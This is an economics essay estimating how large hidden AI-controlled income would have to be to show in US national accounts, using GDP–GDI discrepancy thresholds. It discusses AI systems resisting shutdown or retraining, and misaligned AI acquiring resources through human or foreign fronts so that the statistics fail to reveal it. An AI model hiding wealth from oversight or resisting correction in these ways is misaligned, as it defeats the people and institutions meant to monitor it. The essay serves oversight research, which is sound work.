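# How large hidden AI wealth would have to be to show in national statistics

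## The question, and how a country's economy is counted

National accounts are the statistics in which a government adds up what a country produces, earns, owns and owes. They can expose hidden money, although they weren't designed to, because every payment has a payer and a recipient, and statisticians often get information about the two sides from different people. When the two records don't match, at least one is incomplete or wrong.

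An AI system that trades, runs a business or takes payment for work could control money that no person or company declares. Concealed AI activity here means production, income or assets that an AI system controls and that are unreported or reported under another party's name. How large would this activity have to be to show up in the national accounts? Measurement error makes every statistic vary somewhat, and a hidden sum smaller than that variation (the noise floor) looks like more error. The detection threshold is the smallest hidden sum that a given test would flag with a given probability, at a given rate of false alarms. There appears to be no published calculation of that threshold for AI.

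### Why an AI system might own money, or hide it

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that cannot own anything. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have made a detailed case for changing this.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that a company that builds and owns an AI system will want to switch it off or retrain it whenever a version closer to the company's goals is available. A capable system with different goals does better by resisting, and people do better by stopping it first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would fare better in peace. A general promise of peace would be worthless because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it, but small contracts could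 work. If an AI system could trade a vaccine formula for computing time, keep what it earned and sue when cheated, each bargain would leave both sides a little richer, and the prospect of countless further bargains would be worth more than victory. In their illustration, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 percent of the total to each, and both do better under any peaceful split that gives each more than that. Mutual attack is still possible if each side expects it of the other, so they would grant AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue early, as a signal.

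Contract and property rights also let their holder grow rich, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system could spend its wealth on weapons, on political influence or on making itself more capable. In response, they suggest that the law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and influence, and could require them to disclose information to regulators, including logs of what they used computing power for. The duties they list do not include a limit on how much an AI system may own. *Against Coercion* (2026) also proposes property rights, including inalienable ownership of an AI system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing resources it needs.

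Other writers have proposed limits, but none of the proposals below specifies a sum. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, list restrictions on AI ownership of assets among the ways to stop AI systems from gaining too much influence. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* suggests that letting an AI system spend a limited amount on a person's behalf may be as far as the law can reasonably go for now. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies run by AI systems, owned by identifiable humans and listed in a public registry. They mention that voters might tie the size of such companies to their record of trustworthiness.

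Some state legislators have in effect proposed a limit of zero on AI wealth. Ohio's H.B. 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill had reached a House committee by April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page. Missouri's H.B. 1462 would also bar AI systems from owning property, Fox News reports.

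Kulveit and colleagues expect the incentive to get around a restriction to grow with the value it sacrifices. They have in mind company managers who hand authority to AI systems regardless of the law. Arbel and colleagues think misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals people do not want) would seek resources anyway, and would use less visible routes if they had no legal one. They also doubt a voluntary registry would be enough, because an AI system could present false credentials and some of its trading partners would prefer not to ask.

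Arbel and colleagues, however, argue that once registered AI companies are common, sellers of computing power will be legally protected when they deal with one but not when they deal with an unregistered system, so a runaway copy would struggle to buy computing power to run on. If they are right, an AI system evading a limit would probably need a front, meaning a person or company that appears to be the owner or earner but acts for a hidden controller.

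Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of output, counted separately from labour and capital, and how much AI spends without supervision. Both measures depend on somebody labelling the activity as AI's. If a front conceals the AI's involvement, the only trace left in the national accounts would be totals that don't match.

### Why spending must equal income

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period. Gross domestic income (GDI) measures the same production by the incomes it generates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles both, adding up final spending for GDP and income for GDI (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*).

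An imaginary country whose only final good is bread shows why the totals must agree. In one year, its baker sells households 1,000 loaves at $5 each. The baker buys $2,000 of flour to make them from a miller, who grows the grain.

| | Miller | Baker | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000 | $5,000 | |
| Flour bought | $0 | $2,000 | |
| Wages paid | $1,500 | $1,800 | $3,300 |
| Production taxes | $100 | $300 | $400 |
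| Profit | $400 | $900 | $1,300 |
| Total income | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

Households spend $5,000 on bread, so GDP is $5,000. Adding the miller's sales would count the flour twice, since the price of a loaf already includes it. Every dollar the households spend becomes a wage, a tax or profit. Profit is whatever remains after the other payments, so these incomes add up to $5,000, which is GDI. GDP and GDI stay equal even if some loaves go unsold, because statisticians treat the baker as having bought them as an investment in inventory.

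A real economy has more entries but the same logic:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

GDI = wages and benefits + production taxes less subsidies + profits and other business income + depreciation

GDP excludes imports because another country produced them. It includes depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines, because the price of a product has to cover it.

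In practice the two totals differ because BEA draws them from largely different sources. GDI, for example, uses a quarterly count of jobs and wages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. GDP minus GDI is the statistical discrepancy, which in the United States runs to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in some years. A positive value means that recorded income is lower than recorded spending. Suppose the baker hides all $900 of profit from the tax office while the survey of household spending stays accurate. GDP is still $5,000, GDI drops to $4,100, and the discrepancy is $900. By convention BEA places the discrepancy on the income side, because it regards the sources behind GDP as generally more reliable and timely. This general judgement does not show where the error is in any particular year.

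### Who owns what, at home and abroad

GDP and GDI measure production, so they cannot show who holds the money afterwards. The financial accounts, which the Federal Reserve compiles in the United States, show what each sector owns and owes, by type of financial asset. The sectors are broad groups such as households, banks, other companies, government and the rest of the world. These accounts also have two sides that must match. If the baker deposits $900, the deposit is an asset of the baker and a debt of the bank. For any one kind of asset, such as government bonds, the total held by all sectors must equal the amount that borrowers have issued.

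The third set of accounts records a country's dealings with the rest of the world. One part covers trade and income across the border, and another covers purchases and sales of foreign assets. Suppose an American firm sells software worth $100 to a foreign customer, who pays into the firm's account at a bank in Singapore. A complete record would show both a $100 export and a new $100 claim on a foreign bank. If statisticians learn of the sale but nobody reports the bank account, they have $100 of earnings with no matching asset. They then add a balancing entry of minus $100, called net errors and omissions. If the firm reported the account but not the sale, the entry would be plus $100.

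This entry can pick up money that leaves the country, unlike the statistical discrepancy, which compares two measures of the country's own production. But it is a net figure, so it is zero when unreported outflows and inflows are equal, however large they are.

### Flows and stocks

A flow is an amount over a period, such as income in a year, and a stock is an amount at a date, such as wealth on 31 December. GDP, GDI and net errors and omissions are flows. The financial accounts give both the flow of assets that each sector bought during a period and the stock it held at the end.

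Leaving aside gifts and theft, the two are connected like this:

wealth at the end of the year = wealth at the start + saving + holding gains

A holding gain is a rise in the price of an asset already owned. It adds to wealth but doesn't count towards GDP, because it involves no production. An AI system might control $2 million of shares through a front, do work that adds $100,000 to output, and save all of it. If the shares doubled in price during the year, the system would then control $4.1 million, but only $100,000 of the $2.1 million increase would count towards GDP. A system that grew rich by picking investments could therefore build a very large fortune with little effect on GDP or GDI, however good the underlying data.

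A hidden fortune of $50 billion is a stock and a year's statistical discrepancy is a flow, so the two are not directly comparable. If the owner earned and saved the fortune evenly over ten years, the amount to compare with each year's discrepancy is $5 billion. BEA states quarterly figures at annual rates, as if the quarter's pace had lasted all year, so output of $5 billion in a single quarter counts as $20 billion in that quarter's published figure.

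### What can be wrong with the figures

The statistical discrepancy reveals one kind of error, a disagreement between two measures of the same period.

A revision is the change from an earlier published estimate to a later one for the same period, and it can reveal error in the earlier estimate. BEA first estimates a quarter's GDP about one month after the quarter ends, then publishes further estimates after about two and three months. The first GDI estimate comes later because the data it needs are not yet available. BEA also updates the accounts annually, and about every five years it makes a comprehensive revision that reaches further back. Since upward and downward revisions offset each other in a plain average, BEA also reports the mean absolute revision, which is their average size ignoring the sign. Revisions are an imperfect measure of error. Some replace a guess with real data, but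 Fixler and colleagues explain that others come from changes in the accounts' definitions or methods, so the earlier figure may have been correct by the standards of its time.

Later data do not correct every error. Fixler and colleagues acknowledge that GDP and GDI still differ slightly after comprehensive revisions, because some errors in their components persist. Those errors at least leave a visible gap, but output missing from both measures does not. Suppose a second baker in the invented country sells $500 of bread for cash, and no survey or tax return ever records it. True output is $5,500, but recorded GDP and recorded GDI are both $5,000, so the discrepancy is zero and no revision ever adds the missing $500. GDP and GDI can therefore agree even when both omit the same output.

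Fixler and colleagues explain why BEA cannot give GDP a margin of error like a pollster's. A pollster who questions 1,000 people at random can use the sample size and the variation in the answers to estimate how far the result is likely to be from the whole population's answer. The usual measure of this is the standard error. BEA compiles GDP from surveys, tax records and other administrative data, and fills gaps in the early estimates by projecting trends. Statisticians can calculate the sampling error in a survey, but not the bias in a tax record that leaves out unreported income. They also cannot check the estimate against the true value of GDP, because nobody can observe it.

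BEA therefore speaks of reliability instead of accuracy, and judges it by how much its early estimates change when better data arrive. For real GDP growth (growth adjusted for inflation), Fixler and colleagues calculate a 90 percent interval for the revision from the first estimate to the second, ranging from 0.87 percentage points down to 1.07 up. The interval shows where the second estimate is likely to fall, but not how much output both estimates leave out.

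A noise floor for concealed AI activity has to be estimated from the discrepancies between measures and the revisions to them. This leaves out anything that every measure permanently misses, so the accounts look more accurate than they are. Changes of definition have the opposite effect, because they enlarge revisions even when nobody has made an error. BEA has no figure for the true error, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

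## What a hidden business would leave in the accounts

Whether a hidden business makes GDP and GDI disagree depends on who buys from it and where BEA gets its data on the purchase.

Suppose an AI system runs a consultancy in the United States through a front and sells $10 billion of advice a year. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that the consultancy owns its computers, has no employees and buys nothing from other businesses. The whole $10 billion is then value added, which is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses. It is also income, in the form of profit and depreciation, so complete accounts would include the $10 billion in both GDP and GDI.

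The table gives the result in five situations, two of which have a variant. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year. They follow from the definitions of GDP and GDI and are not published estimates.

| Situation | Belongs in US GDP | Recorded in GDP | Recorded in GDI | Change in the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The front reports everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Businesses buy and record the cost; the seller's income goes unreported | 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
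| Households buy; the seller reports nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The work takes place abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The work takes place in the US, but a foreign front sends the bills | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The money comes from theft, trading or rising asset prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The front reports trading gains as ordinary income | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

### A front that reports everything

If the front is a registered company with a human owner, and it files accurate tax returns and answers every government survey, GDP and GDI will both include the full $10 billion. No gap would appear between them, even if the business were a hundred times larger.

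These accounts are correct, because the income legally belongs to the front while the law treats AI systems as tools that cannot own anything. *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), quotes the international definition of production, which requires an "institutional unit", such as a company or a household, to take responsibility for the work and own the product or be entitled to the payment. The front meets this description. BEA classifies economic activity by sector, type of product, function, industry and legal form, but not by who gives the owner instructions.

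A consultancy with $10 billion of output and no staff might look odd in its industry's statistics, because output would rise without new jobs. But a firm that openly used AI for the work would have the same effect.

### Business customers who deduct the cost

Now suppose the consultancy sells its advice to carmakers and declares none of its income. The carmakers sell $100 billion of cars to households, pay $70 billion in wages and $10 billion to the consultancy, and keep $20 billion as profit. Household spending on the cars, whose price covers the advice, adds $100 billion to GDP. On the income side, BEA finds $70 billion of wages and $20 billion of profit, a total of $90 billion. It misses the consultancy's $10 billion profit, so the discrepancy rises by that amount.

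This gap appears only if the carmakers record the payment. They have a good reason to, because deducting it as a cost reduces their taxable profit. If they left it out, they would declare $30 billion of profit instead of $20 billion. GDI would then equal GDP at $100 billion, because the consultancy's income would be counted as the carmakers' profit.

*Measuring Underground Economy Can Be Done, but It Is Difficult* (2015) describes a similar mechanism for informal work in general. The income measure relies on the value added of registered firms, while part of the spending measure comes from what buyers report, so informal work can appear in spending but not in income. The Bureau of Economic Analysis adds an allowance for misreported income, but in a 2011 presentation it described the estimates as imprecise because it lacked timely, comprehensive data. The allowance would therefore probably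 not grow to match a newly hidden business.

### Households who buy from an unrecorded seller

Households that pay for advice, for example on their personal finances, usually have no business accounts in which to record the cost, so whether GDP includes the purchase depends on how BEA measures consumer spending. In the previous section's imaginary country, the baker's hidden profit left a gap because households reported their spending in a survey, but in the United States BEA relies mostly on data from sellers.

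A later chapter of the handbook, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2023), describes the procedure. For most kinds of consumer spending, BEA starts with the value of domestic output from the Economic Census, a survey of businesses conducted every five years. For most services, that value is the sellers' receipts. BEA adds imports and subtracts exports and changes in inventory to get the supply available within the country. It divides that supply among households and other buyers, then adds trade margins, transport costs and taxes to get what consumers paid. Between censuses, it updates many of the services estimates with annual and quarterly surveys of service firms.

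A seller that hides its receipts from all of these surveys adds nothing to the recorded supply, so BEA has no purchase to assign to households. GDP omits the $10 billion and GDI omits the same amount of profit, so the discrepancy between them does not change. A consultancy without employees might be especially easy to miss, because BEA has to make a separate adjustment to extend the census figures to businesses without payroll.

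BEA doesn't get all its figures from sellers. It takes the cost of leasing cars from a survey of consumers, for example, and estimates rents from the American Community Survey. For some services, such as car repairs, its early estimates also draw on payment-card data, which might pick up a seller that no business survey had reached. By its third estimate of the quarter, though, BEA bases the car-repair figure on sellers' reports.

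BEA would not try to count any illegal services the consultancy sold, such as hacking to order. It accepts that illegal production belongs in GDP in principle, but leaves it out of the US accounts because there are no data to measure it.

The consultancy's own purchases could leave a small trace. Suppose it rents $2 billion of computing power from a company that reports the sale, and charges households $12 billion, so its value added is still $10 billion. GDI then includes $2 billion of income from the computing, and BEA has to assign the computing to some buyer. If BEA assigns it to other businesses, GDP includes no final purchase to match the $2 billion, and the discrepancy falls by that amount. If BEA assigns it to households, GDP also rises by $2 billion and the totals match. The consultancy's own $10 billion doesn't create a gap in either case.

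### Income earned or kept abroad

GDP covers production inside a country's borders, whoever owns the business. If the consultancy runs on servers in another country and serves customers there, its output does not belong in US GDP, even if the front is an American.

The front's profit does belong in gross national product (GNP) and gross national income (GNI), which cover what a country's residents earn anywhere in the world. BEA calculates GNP by adding net income from abroad to GDP, and GNI by adding the same figure to GDI. If nobody reports the foreign profit, GNP and GNI are both $10 billion too low, so the difference between them, the statistical discrepancy, doesn't change.

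A foreign front can also hide work done at home. Suppose the consultancy's servers are in the United States and its customers are the American carmakers, but a company registered elsewhere sends the bills. The carmakers report an import. BEA counts the full price of the cars in household spending and then subtracts the $10 billion import, so GDP is $10 billion too low. GDI is too low by the same amount because no American business has declared the profit. If BEA's trade data missed the import, BEA would subtract nothing and the discrepancy would rise by $10 billion, as it does when an openly American seller hides its income.

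Keeping money abroad affects the accounts differently from earning it there. If the front declares all its US income and then moves the profit to a foreign bank, GDP and GDI are both correct, and any trace would be in net errors and omissions.

### Theft, trading and rising prices

An AI system could also become rich without producing anything, through theft or holding gains (increases in the price of assets it already owns). BEA counts neither as income. If the system stole $10 billion of cryptocurrency, its gain would equal its victims' loss, so the theft would only transfer existing assets. A system that traded constantly would have a small effect on the accounts, because its brokers' commissions are payments for a service.

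Trading gains can still get into GDI by mistake. CEPR's *Realized Capital Gains Provide More Evidence on Quirk in GDP Data*, a note from a Washington think tank, argues that some people probably report short-term gains as ordinary income on their tax returns, and that this seems to explain part of the movement in the discrepancy. If the front did this with $10 billion of trading gains, GDI would include $10 billion that didn't come from production, and the discrepancy would fall by $10 billion. If the front also had $10 billion of undeclared sales to carmakers, those would raise the discrepancy by the same amount, leaving it unchanged.

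### When hidden output makes a gap

All the cases that involve US production follow one rule. Let V be the value added of the business, *s* the share of it that reaches GDP through BEA's spending data, and *i* the share that reaches GDI through its income data. Then

change in the discrepancy = (*s* − *i*) × V

If the carmakers deduct the cost and the consultancy hides its profit, *s* is 1 and *i* is 0, so this one-sided concealment raises the discrepancy by the full $10 billion. If households buy from a seller that no survey reaches, the concealment is two-sided. Both shares are 0, and the discrepancy doesn't change however large V is. It also doesn't change if a front reports everything, because both shares are then 1.

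A test based on the discrepancy therefore has a detection threshold only when *s* and *i* differ. Suppose the smallest change that the test can reliably pick out is T, which depends on how much the discrepancy varies in ordinary years. The smallest business that the test can detect then has a value added of

V = T ÷ |*s* − *i*|

A consultancy that makes a quarter of its sales to businesses and the rest to households, and declares no income, has an *s* of about 0.25 and an *i* of 0. It would have to be four times as large as one that sold only to businesses for the test to detect it. If *s* and *i* differed by 0.01, it would have to be a hundred times as large.

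When a hidden earner later spends the money, the spending can add to the discrepancy between the expenditure and income measures of GDP if the expenditure data include purchases that the income data miss. Matthews (1984) makes an argument of this kind in *The GDP residual error and the black economy*. Unrecorded work makes the income measure too low, but the expenditure measure picks up some of what people buy with their earnings from it, so the residual between the two should grow as the black economy grows. But if the consultancy spends its $10 billion on computers from an American manufacturer that reports its sales, investment rises by $10 billion and so does the recorded income of the manufacturer and its suppliers, which leaves the discrepancy unchanged.

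If the front were a person who spent the money on consumer goods, recorded personal saving would fall. BEA calculates saving as income minus spending and taxes, and it would record the spending but not the income. But households save less for many ordinary reasons, so the fall would be weak evidence of anything hidden.

### From a gap to its cause

If the discrepancy did rise by $10 billion, the hidden consultancy could explain it, but so could an overestimate of restaurant sales or an underestimate of wages. The discrepancy is the net result of errors in all the components of GDP and GDI, so a hidden business with $30 billion of value added, together with a $20 billion overestimate of wages, would also raise it by $10 billion.

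A larger gap is easier to detect, but its cause is no easier to identify. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, describes a swing of three percentage points in the discrepancy within two quarters. Three percent of 2012 GDP, which BEA's handbook gives as $16.3 trillion, is about $490 billion, or 49 of these consultancies. The newsletter says the most likely explanation was the limits of the available data, and that revisions would probably narrow the gap.

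Other gaps between GDI and GDP also had more ordinary explanations. In one case, according to the newsletter The Overshoot, GDI had overstated wages and greatly understated dividends. The newsletter attributed a later fall in GDI relative to GDP mostly to a reported 31 percent drop in businesses' net interest payments since 2022. This is one analyst's reading and cannot exclude hidden income, but it suggests that large gaps can arise without it.

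*Measuring Underground Economy Can Be Done, but It Is Difficult* reaches a similar conclusion about using the gap to estimate the informal economy, because nobody can separate the informal part from ordinary statistical error. It adds that statisticians prefer the two measures to be as close as possible, so unreconciled figures would be a better guide than published ones.

BEA's input-output accounts, which trace what each industry sells to every other, might narrow the search. If carmakers and other firms reported buying $10 billion more advice than consultancies reported selling, the mismatch would point to undeclared consultancy income. But where BEA estimates purchases by dividing sellers' reported output among the buyers, advice that nobody reports selling is missing from the purchases too.

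Even if investigators traced a gap in the accounts to undeclared consultancy income, they could not tell from the accounts that an AI system had earned it, because a human consultant who evaded tax on the same $10 billion would leave the same entries.

### Tax returns and ownership records

A front company would also have to file tax returns, name its owners and open bank accounts, and an investigator can examine all of these without GDP data. A company with $10 billion of income, a single owner and no staff would probably attract attention. Errors in the statistics for the rest of the economy would not affect a search of one company's records, so an investigator could find much smaller businesses than national statistics could reveal.

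The objection gives good reason to think that a hidden AI business could be noticed by other means, but it does not lower the size at which the business would show in the national accounts. Tax compliance can even remove the evidence from the accounts. Once the consultancy that sells to carmakers declares its profit, GDI includes the missing $10 billion and the gap between GDP and GDI closes.

Tax records are also useful when only one side of a transaction conceals it. A tax office could compare the carmakers' deductions with the consultancy's return, or notice that there was no return. Comparing GDP with GDI similarly checks spending against income, but tax records would also identify the businesses involved. The tax office would have less evidence if the customers were households and the seller filed nothing, or if the seller was a company abroad. It would then need records from banks or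 foreign governments.

Ownership records also name only the legal owner. A person who lists themselves as the owner of the consultancy may be telling the truth, even if an AI system makes every decision. An investigator would need evidence of control, such as the owner's messages or logs of computing use like those that Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to disclose.

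## The gap between US output and US income, 1946 to 2025

A hidden business changes the statistical discrepancy if it changes GDP and GDI by different amounts. How noticeable that change would be depends on how much the discrepancy normally varies. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the discrepancy for each year from 1946 to 2025 in *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy as a Percentage of GDP, Transactions*. The table below groups these figures by decade, in percent of GDP.

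| Years | Average | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1955 | 0.66 | −0.09 | 1.15 |
| 1956–1965 | −0.09 | −0.45 | 0.13 |
| 1966–1975 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 1976–1985 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 1.71 |
| 1986–1995 | 1.42 | 0.05 | 2.27 |
| 1996–2005 | −0.38 | −1.10 | 0.71 |
| 2006–2015 | −0.09 | −1.52 | 1.32 |
| 2016–2025 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.17 |

Recorded income was lower than recorded spending in 57 of the 80 years, including every year from 1965 to 1997. The decade averages above and the thresholds below are calculations from this series, not published estimates.

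### A threshold for a single year

Suppose that a hidden business sells only to companies that deduct the cost, and declares none of its income, so that all of its value added goes into the discrepancy. Then

observed gap = baseline + hidden sum + noise

The baseline is the average gap without the hidden business, and the noise is the variation around it. The simplest assumption is a baseline of zero, which fits the last 30 years well because the gap averaged 0.005 percent of GDP from 1996 to 2025.

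The standard deviation measures how far the yearly values typically lie from their average. For 1996–2025 it is 0.73 percent of GDP. The income figures in FRED's *Gross Domestic Income* average $30.53 trillion for 2025. Adding that year's discrepancy of $0.23 trillion gives a GDP of about $30.8 trillion, so the standard deviation is about $224 billion.

An analyst has to choose how large a gap must be to count as an alarm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 1.645 standard deviations in 5 percent of years. The threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate is therefore 1.645 × $224 billion, or about $369 billion (1.2 percent of GDP).

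A hidden sum of exactly $369 billion would trigger the alarm only half the time, because the noise is as likely to be negative as positive. To trigger it in 80 percent of years (a power of 80 percent, in statistical language), the sum must be larger by another 0.842 standard deviations. This gives the general formula:

threshold = (*z* for false alarms + *z* for power) × standard deviation

To show in the gap between US output and US income, hidden AI wealth would have to reach (1.645 + 0.842) × $224 billion = $557 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP. That is about 56 of the $10 billion consultancies in the previous section.

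The test does not become blind just below $557 billion, but its performance falls off quickly:

| Hidden sum in one year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| $10 billion | 5.5% |
| $50 billion | 8% |
| $100 billion | 12% |
| $200 billion | 23% |
| $369 billion | 50% |
| $557 billion | 80% |
| $737 billion | 95% |

Hiding $10 billion would barely change the chance of an alarm. Even at $100 billion, the test would miss the business in about seven years out of eight.

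With a 5 percent false alarm rate, a yearly test would raise a false alarm about once every 20 years, which is probably too often for a government that wants to avoid false accusations. Cutting the rate to 1 percent while keeping the power at 80 percent raises the threshold to $710 billion. Increasing the power to 95 percent as well raises it to $890 billion.

The 5 percent line roughly fits the record. It should produce one or two false alarms in 30 years, and two years, 2008 and 2009, were above it. But 30 values are few for estimating a standard deviation. If each year's noise were independent, a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation would put the threshold between $444 billion and $749 billion. The years are not independent, so the real uncertainty is wider.

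A calmer period gives a lower threshold, though not a small one. The gap varied least in 1946–1975, when its standard deviation around the period's average was 0.41 percent of GDP. If the gap still varied that little, the threshold at 2025 GDP would be $315 billion.

All of this assumes the most easily detected kind of concealment. A consultancy that made only a quarter of its sales to businesses would have to be four times as large, with about $2.2 trillion of hidden output (7 percent of GDP), for the same 80 percent chance of detection.

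### A hidden flow that lasts for years

A business that hid the same amount every year would be easier to detect, because positive and negative noise partly cancel when averaged over several years. If each year's noise were independent, averaging *n* years would divide the standard deviation by the square root of *n*, so ten years of data would lower the threshold from $557 billion to $176 billion.

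But high gaps tend to follow high gaps. The correlation between one year's value and the next is 0.57 for 1996–2025, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For example, GDI exceeded GDP nine years in a row from 1998 to 2006. Because of this correlation, ten consecutive years of data contain much less independent information than ten unrelated years would.

A common way to allow for this is to assume that the correlation fades by the same factor each year. It is then *r* = 0.57 between neighbouring years, *r*² = 0.32 between years two apart, and so on. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of an average over *n* years is then

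variance of one year × (1/*n*) × [1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − *k*/*n*) × *r*^*k* for *k* = 1 to *n* − 1]

The variance of a ten-year average is 0.304 times the yearly variance, compared with 0.1 times if the years were independent. The standard deviation of the average is 0.40 percent of GDP, and the threshold is about $307 billion a year. Thirty years of data would lower the threshold to about $189 billion a year.

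Detection at these lower thresholds takes longer. A business that hid $307 billion a year would have accumulated about $3.1 trillion of undeclared income by the end of the tenth year, when the analyst's chance of noticing reached 80 percent.

The analyst could also use the correlation to look for a hidden business that appears all at once. If last year's gap was 1 percent of GDP, the best simple forecast for this year is 0.57 percent, and the analyst would test only the difference between the actual gap and the forecast. That difference has a standard deviation √(1 − 0.57²) = 0.82 times that of the gap itself, which lowers the threshold for such a business to about $458 billion.

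That method would mostly miss gradual growth. A business that took 20 years to reach $458 billion would add about $23 billion a year. Each year's forecast would already include part of what the business hid the year before, so no single year's surprise would come near the threshold.

### Nobody knows the baseline

The ten-year figure of $307 billion assumes that the average gap would be zero without the hidden business. The longer series makes that assumption hard to defend. From 1976 to 1995, the gap was positive every year and averaged 1.29 percent of GDP, which would be $396 billion a year at 2025 GDP.

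An analyst who applied the 1.2 percent line to those 20 years would have flagged 12 of them. The series cannot show whether people were hiding income on that scale or BEA's sources for spending and income disagreed for some other reason. So if an AI system began to hide $396 billion a year in the United States, the discrepancy could look much as it did in the 1980s.

The analyst could estimate the baseline from earlier years instead of assuming it. The test would then compare the average gap over ten years of hidden activity with the average over the ten years before. Because both averages are noisy, the threshold rises from $307 billion to about $412 billion a year, under the same assumptions about correlation.

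Even this is optimistic, because decade averages have varied more than the fading correlation predicts. The eight averages in the table at the start of this section have a standard deviation of 0.63 percent of GDP, compared with 0.40 percent in the model. With the observed standard deviation, and the 80-year average gap of 0.46 percent as the baseline, the ten-year threshold is about $480 billion a year. Eight decades are too few to make that number precise, but it suggests that waiting ten years might lower the one-year threshold of $557 billion by much less than the model implies.

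The historical series may already contain concealed activity. If Americans had hidden the same share of GDP from the income data every year since 1946, that share would be part of the baseline, and no test of this kind could find it. These tests can detect only a change in the total hidden share, so a fall in human tax evasion could offset a rise in concealed AI income.

### The large gaps of 2023 to 2025

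The discrepancy was almost zero in 2022, then $326 billion in 2023, $296 billion in 2024 and $230 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Statistical Discrepancy, Transactions*. The 2023 figure is the largest in the series in dollars, but as a share of GDP (1.17 percent) it is well below the 1993 peak.

None of the three years crosses the one-year threshold of 1.2 percent of GDP. The jump from 2022 to 2023 was big enough to trigger the test for a sudden start, which has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. But the same test would also have raised an alarm in 2008, and two alarms in 30 years are about what chance would produce. The average for the three years is 0.98 percent, just above the three-year threshold of 0.97 percent. This is weak evidence, because anyone who picks out those years has already seen that they are high. The average for 2008–2010 was higher, at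 1.03 percent.

The gap also shrank in both 2024 and 2025. If a growing hidden AI business accounted for most of the gap, it should have widened. A smaller hidden business could still have grown while other errors shrank.

These figures may have changed, because both FRED tables predate the annual update that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) published on 30 September 2026. That update reopened the accounts for revision from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026, but not the values up to 2020. Without 2021–2025, the standard deviation is 0.71 percent of GDP and the one-year threshold is $542 billion on 2025 GDP, so the main result does not depend on the reopened years.

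### What combining GDP and GDI can do

GDP and GDI are imperfect measures of the same output, so an economist can combine them to get a better one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the simplest combination, their arithmetic average, adjusted for inflation with the GDP price index (FRED, *Real Average of GDP and GDI*). In its second estimate for April to June 2026, BEA (2026) reported annualised growth of 1.5 percent in real GDP, 2.2 percent in real GDI and 1.8 percent in the average. The September update raised these to 2.2, 2.6 and 2.4 percent (Financial Express, *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, 2026).

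To see what averaging does to a hidden sum, write *Y* for true output, *H* for the hidden sum, and *a* and *b* for the other errors in the two measures. If GDP includes the hidden output and GDI omits it, then

GDP = *Y* + *a*

GDI = *Y* − *H* + *b*

average = *Y* − *H*/2 + (*a* + *b*)/2

GDP − GDI = *H* + *a* − *b*

If the errors in GDP and GDI are independent and equally large, a standard deviation of $224 billion in the gap implies about $158 billion in each measure and $112 billion in their average. Averaging would therefore reduce the error by about 29 percent. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because GDP and GDI share some data and can both omit the same business, and averaging does not remove errors they share.

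The average can't be used to find *H*, however, because it also contains *Y*, which nobody knows. A hidden business of $100 billion would lower the average by $50 billion, which looks the same as the economy producing slightly less. Changing the weights doesn't help, because *Y* drops out only when the two weights add up to zero, as they do when GDI is subtracted from GDP. Every such combination is a multiple of the discrepancy, so it has the same ratio of hidden sum to noise.

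Filtering goes further than averaging by estimating true output from the present and past values of both measures, weighting each according to how its errors usually behave. It can take into account, for instance, that a gap tends to shrink by about 43 percent in a year. For hidden income that starts suddenly, this lowers the detection threshold from $557 billion to $458 billion, as calculated earlier. But a filter designed to estimate output would tend to remove a lasting gap as measurement error, so an analyst looking for hidden income would need to study what the filter removes.

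Choosing the weights also requires distinguishing what economists call noise from news. Suppose true growth is 1 percent in some years and 3 percent in others. An estimate based on a small survey might vary between 0 and 4 percent because sampling error adds noise. An estimate based on past trends might be 2 percent every year because it misses the news, meaning the actual changes in growth. If one measure of output varies more than the other, it may contain more noise and deserve less weight, or contain more news and deserve more. The discrepancy alone cannot establish which is true, because it is only the difference between the two measures.

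### Why GDP and GDI differ

Combining the two measures leaves the hidden sum mixed with the noise, so the analyst would need to know what causes the noise. If some of the noise had a known cause, they could subtract that part and test what remained.

*Economic interpretations of the statistical discrepancy* (2000), a journal article written when the gap was around minus $100 billion, rejects BEA's convention of attributing the gap to the income side alone. Its abstract notes that a significant gap had remained after many comprehensive revisions, and the article argues that the gap is not random. The long runs of positive and negative years since 1946 support that argument, but they do not show which side is wrong, because a spending survey that overcounts every year would produce the same pattern as a tax record that undercounts.

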